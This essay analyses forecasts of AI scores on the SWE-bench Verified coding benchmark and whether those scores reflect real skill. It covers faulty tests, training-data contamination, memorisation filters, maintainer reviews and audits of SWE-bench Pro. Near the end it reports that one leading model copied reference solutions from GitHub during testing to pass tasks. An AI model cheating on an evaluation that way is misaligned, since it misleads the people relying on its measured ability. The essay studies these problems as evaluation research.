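Most of these forecasts were too high or too early. They all concern the same series of scores, so their errors are not independent evidence that forecasters overestimated progress. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview four months sooner, the end-of-2025 forecasts of 87% and 88% would have been too low, and the January 2026 median for 90% would have been slightly late.

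The ranges give equally weak evidence. The middle 50% range is known for four of the forecasts, and it contained the outcome for all but the Harvard group's. Even if the four questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated group would capture at least three of the four outcomes 5 times in 16. Two of the three successful ranges were also very wide, covering 16 and 19 months.

Comparing forecasts with simple rules is a better test of skill. A straight line through the best leaderboard scores of August and December 2024 would have reached 100% around the end of June 2025. Assuming no change from the 62.2% at the end of December 2024 would have missed the end-of-2025 outcome by 18.7 points. The survey median beat both rules comfortably, so respondents anticipated that progress would continue but slow. The survey did slightly worse than the S-curve of Pimpale and colleagues, but a difference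 of one point on one question doesn't establish which method is better.

The answers to the date questions also depended on when companies chose to publish scores, which has little to do with coding ability. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published a score. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card, its detailed report on a model's abilities and risks, without releasing the model commercially. If Anthropic had kept the results private, the first published score above 90% might not have come until Fable 5 in June. The Metaculus forecasters' error would then have been two months larger, even though their understanding of AI would have been the same.

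## Whether high scores still measured coding skill

A forecast that AI will pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified is interesting mainly if the score reflects how well AI systems can program. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, concluded that the score no longer reflected this for the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct patches, and models had been trained on some of the answers.

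### Faulty tests and the ceiling they imply

OpenAI first reviewed the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in about 82 tasks, or 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced the details of one particular fix and rejected others that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

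One of the narrow tests belongs to a task called pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for errors and comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes declaring what kind of value a variable holds. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

There are many ways to fix this. The human programmer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the user's report doesn't mention, and the hidden test file starts by importing a function of that name. If a system's patch has no such function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The task then scores zero, even if the patch fixes the diagrams.

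The tests for one SymPy task are too broad. The gold patch fixed three separately reported problems with one function. The tests cover all three, but the AI system sees only one of the reports. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, an average of 469.5 tasks per run. Only 418 of the 500 tasks lie outside the 82 faulty ones, so it must have solved an average of at least 51.5 faulty tasks. If all 82 had been unsolvable, the highest possible score would have been 418 ÷ 500, or 83.6%. The record in February was 80.9%, just below that limit, so it was reasonable to suspect that faulty tests had caused the recent slowdown. However, a forecaster who treated the audit as a hard limit would have ruled out 90%.

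Other estimates of the number of faulty tasks vary widely. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, which is lower than OpenAI's figure largely because they started from a smaller pool of 85 unsolved tasks. If 59.4% of those 85 tasks were faulty, the total would be about 50, or 10% of the benchmark.

The highest estimate comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026). Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a competent developer's correct fix could fail. They flagged a task only if both models judged that it could. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and earlier results, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks across SWE-bench Verified.

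| Faulty tasks | Highest score if none can be solved | Faulty tasks needed for 93.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (5%) | 95.0% | none |
| 50 (10%) | 90.0% | 20 |
| 82 (16.4%) | 83.6% | 52 |
| 117 (23.4%) | 76.6% | 87 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July 2026, above even the highest of these limits. Models had probably solved some faulty tasks before then. In Epoch AI's runs, at least one model had solved 87% of the 484 tasks that Epoch uses, or about 421, which is a few more than the 418 that OpenAI's audit leaves as possibly sound.

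### How a system can pass a faulty test

The faults made the flagged tasks much harder but not impossible. A narrow test, for example, still accepts correct patches that happen to match the original programmer's choices. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, which could include tasks it sometimes solved. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

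To check whether the tests were rejecting correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Looser tests also let through more wrong patches, so for comparison they had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct, but the evidence is not fully independent because the model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two judges.

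Sometimes a system can infer what the tests require from the surrounding code. In a few tasks that the judges flagged but human reviewers had approved, the tests require a particular list order or the exact wording of an error message, and nearly all the leading systems pass them. A system that follows a project's conventions will often make the same choices as the project's programmers, and following conventions is a useful skill in real work.

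Inference is a less convincing explanation for a pass when the test requires an arbitrary detail. In one Django task, a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The only change requested in the bug report is to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail. To pass, a system has to guess the required value, find a hint of it in the repository or have memorized it.

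OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found that the model appeared to rely on memory for one of them. That task's tests require a new setting, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. According to the model's written reasoning, the setting might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and the code it was working on was a development version of 4.1. A programmer working on the bug at the time could not have known that the setting would be added.

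The totals alone don't show how many of the 52 faulty tasks Mythos Preview solved by inference and how many from memory. Luck is unlikely to explain most of them. At the 31% success rate that Aggarwal and Hu found, a system would solve about 25 of OpenAI's 82 tasks, roughly half the number Mythos Preview needed. The comparison is rough because the two lists of tasks differ and Mythos Preview is stronger than the leaderboard systems.

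### What the models had already seen

OpenAI also looked for memorised answers directly. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what another model knew about the task. The target models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judging model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained beyond what the prompt supplied. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the target model.

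All three models reproduced fixes or task text. Given only django-11099, the label for the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash produced the faulty pattern, the corrected pattern ending in `\Z` and the line numbers of the change. Given part of another Django task's title, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix adds. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

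These results prove that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI published examples but no count. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not use it in an ordinary run, and may not need it. In the username task, the user's report already proposed the `\Z` that fixed the bug, so remembering the gold patch would have added little.

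Independent researchers have tried to measure the effect by comparing familiar tasks with less familiar ones. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a project's name and a bug report, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. The models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 50% to 68% on newer issues from the same projects. No model exceeded 53% on issues from other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

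Some of that gap may exist because OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks with vague descriptions from SWE-bench Verified, and a clear description makes the right file easier to guess. The fairly small drop on newer issues also suggests that much of the advantage came from knowing the projects well rather than from memorising individual fixes.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reported a larger gap. Given only the bug report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file that needed editing in 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12% in BeetleBox, a similar collection of bugs. But naming every file is harder when a fix touches several, and most fixes in SWE-bench Verified are small. When naming one correct file was enough, the figures were 73% and 43%, so the ratio fell from more than five to less than two.

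The most direct attempt to put a number on familiarity is by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified while keeping the bugs and the behaviour of the code the same. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fix. All four models that they tested did worse:

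| Model | Original score | Score with disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its drop is the largest.

The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A proportional drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden.

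The drops also reflect more than the loss of memorised fixes. The new names caused most of the decline, and they also prevent a model from using the ordinary knowledge of Django that a human expert would have. In one case the model needed 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch. But a model might still recognise a memorised bug despite the new names. So familiarity probably added several points to these four models' scores, though how much came from remembered solutions is unknown, and none of the four was close to the record.

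### Anthropic's memorisation filter

Anthropic answered the charge of contamination when it published Mythos Preview's score. A Claude model compared each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model being tested had memorised the gold patch. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program separately searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any compared model's attempt at a task, Anthropic treated that task as possibly memorised for all the models.

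Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off. At its reference setting of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

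One objection is that the developer tested its own product and used its own model as the judge. The filter could also miss some memorization, because it looks for patches that resemble the gold patch. A model can benefit from remembering a single detail, such as the name `get_annotation`, and write everything else differently. The judge might then find little overlap, even though the remembered name would determine whether the patch passed.

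Anthropic's results also contain some evidence that Mythos Preview had memorised solutions. In one task it worked out and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the reference patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' success rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledged that this pattern would appear if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

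Results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, support Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% there, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had more room for improvement on that benchmark, so failures are a fairer comparison than gains in score. Mythos Preview had about half as many failures as Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro and about a third as many on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the jump therefore seems to come from better coding, with some from memorisation on the hardest tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, reports that Anthropic screened for memorisation again when it released Opus 4.7.

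### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, strengthened the benchmark's tests and rechecked 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 leaderboard systems. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, almost one in five, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Correcting for overly strict tests would instead raise scores. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, the top 30 systems would each gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points. Both corrections are probably too large, since added tests can be too strict and loosened tests can accept bad patches. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches partly cancel out in a system's overall score, so the score may be closer to its true rate of correct fixes than the number of wrong verdicts suggests.

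### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each patch.

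The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

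Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The results were very similar when METR also counted patches that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, so the gap wasn't just due to maintainers being fussy about final details.

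The conditions were in some ways unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thought better instructions might solve many of the problems and did not claim to have found a basic limit on ability. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, and all the patches came from a single scaffold. The newest model in the study predates every single-attempt score above 80%, so the acceptance rate for later systems could be quite different.

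METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If this difference is real, the benchmark increasingly exaggerated progress. But the evidence is thin, because the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank to about four points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that had held the record.

One of METR's smaller results is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. If overly strict tests were common, they would probably have found more. But the sample is small, and the maintainers also rejected many patches that had passed, so they were applying a higher standard than whether the code worked.

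### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it advised developers to report SWE-bench Pro scores instead. The public part of that benchmark has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and many of the fixes span several files. In OpenAI's contamination probe, no model could produce a complete gold patch from SWE-bench Pro.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, while the record on SWE-bench Verified had taken 15 months to rise from 33.2% to 80.9%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of the 286 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30%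 of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, about five months after making it.

If the 200 tasks had all been unsolvable, no system could have scored above 72.6%, but here too the record was already higher. This is partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little, which makes them easier to pass than they should be. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

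In October 2026 a team from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, and the AI developer Reflection AI released a repaired version of that benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. The instructions for many tasks had left out a requirement that the tests enforced, so the team added it. A second engineer then solved the task from the new instructions alone, to confirm that they were sufficient.

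The team also found cheating that doesn't depend on memory. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub during the test on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

On the repaired benchmark, with the internet blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, all but about four. This suggests that faulty tasks had caused many of the best systems' earlier failures. It also leaves almost no room to measure further progress, although a subset of 51 hard tasks still separates weaker systems, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%. Even after the repairs, high scores could partly reflect memory. Blocking the internet stops a model from looking up a fix, but the tasks come from public code that it may have seen in training.
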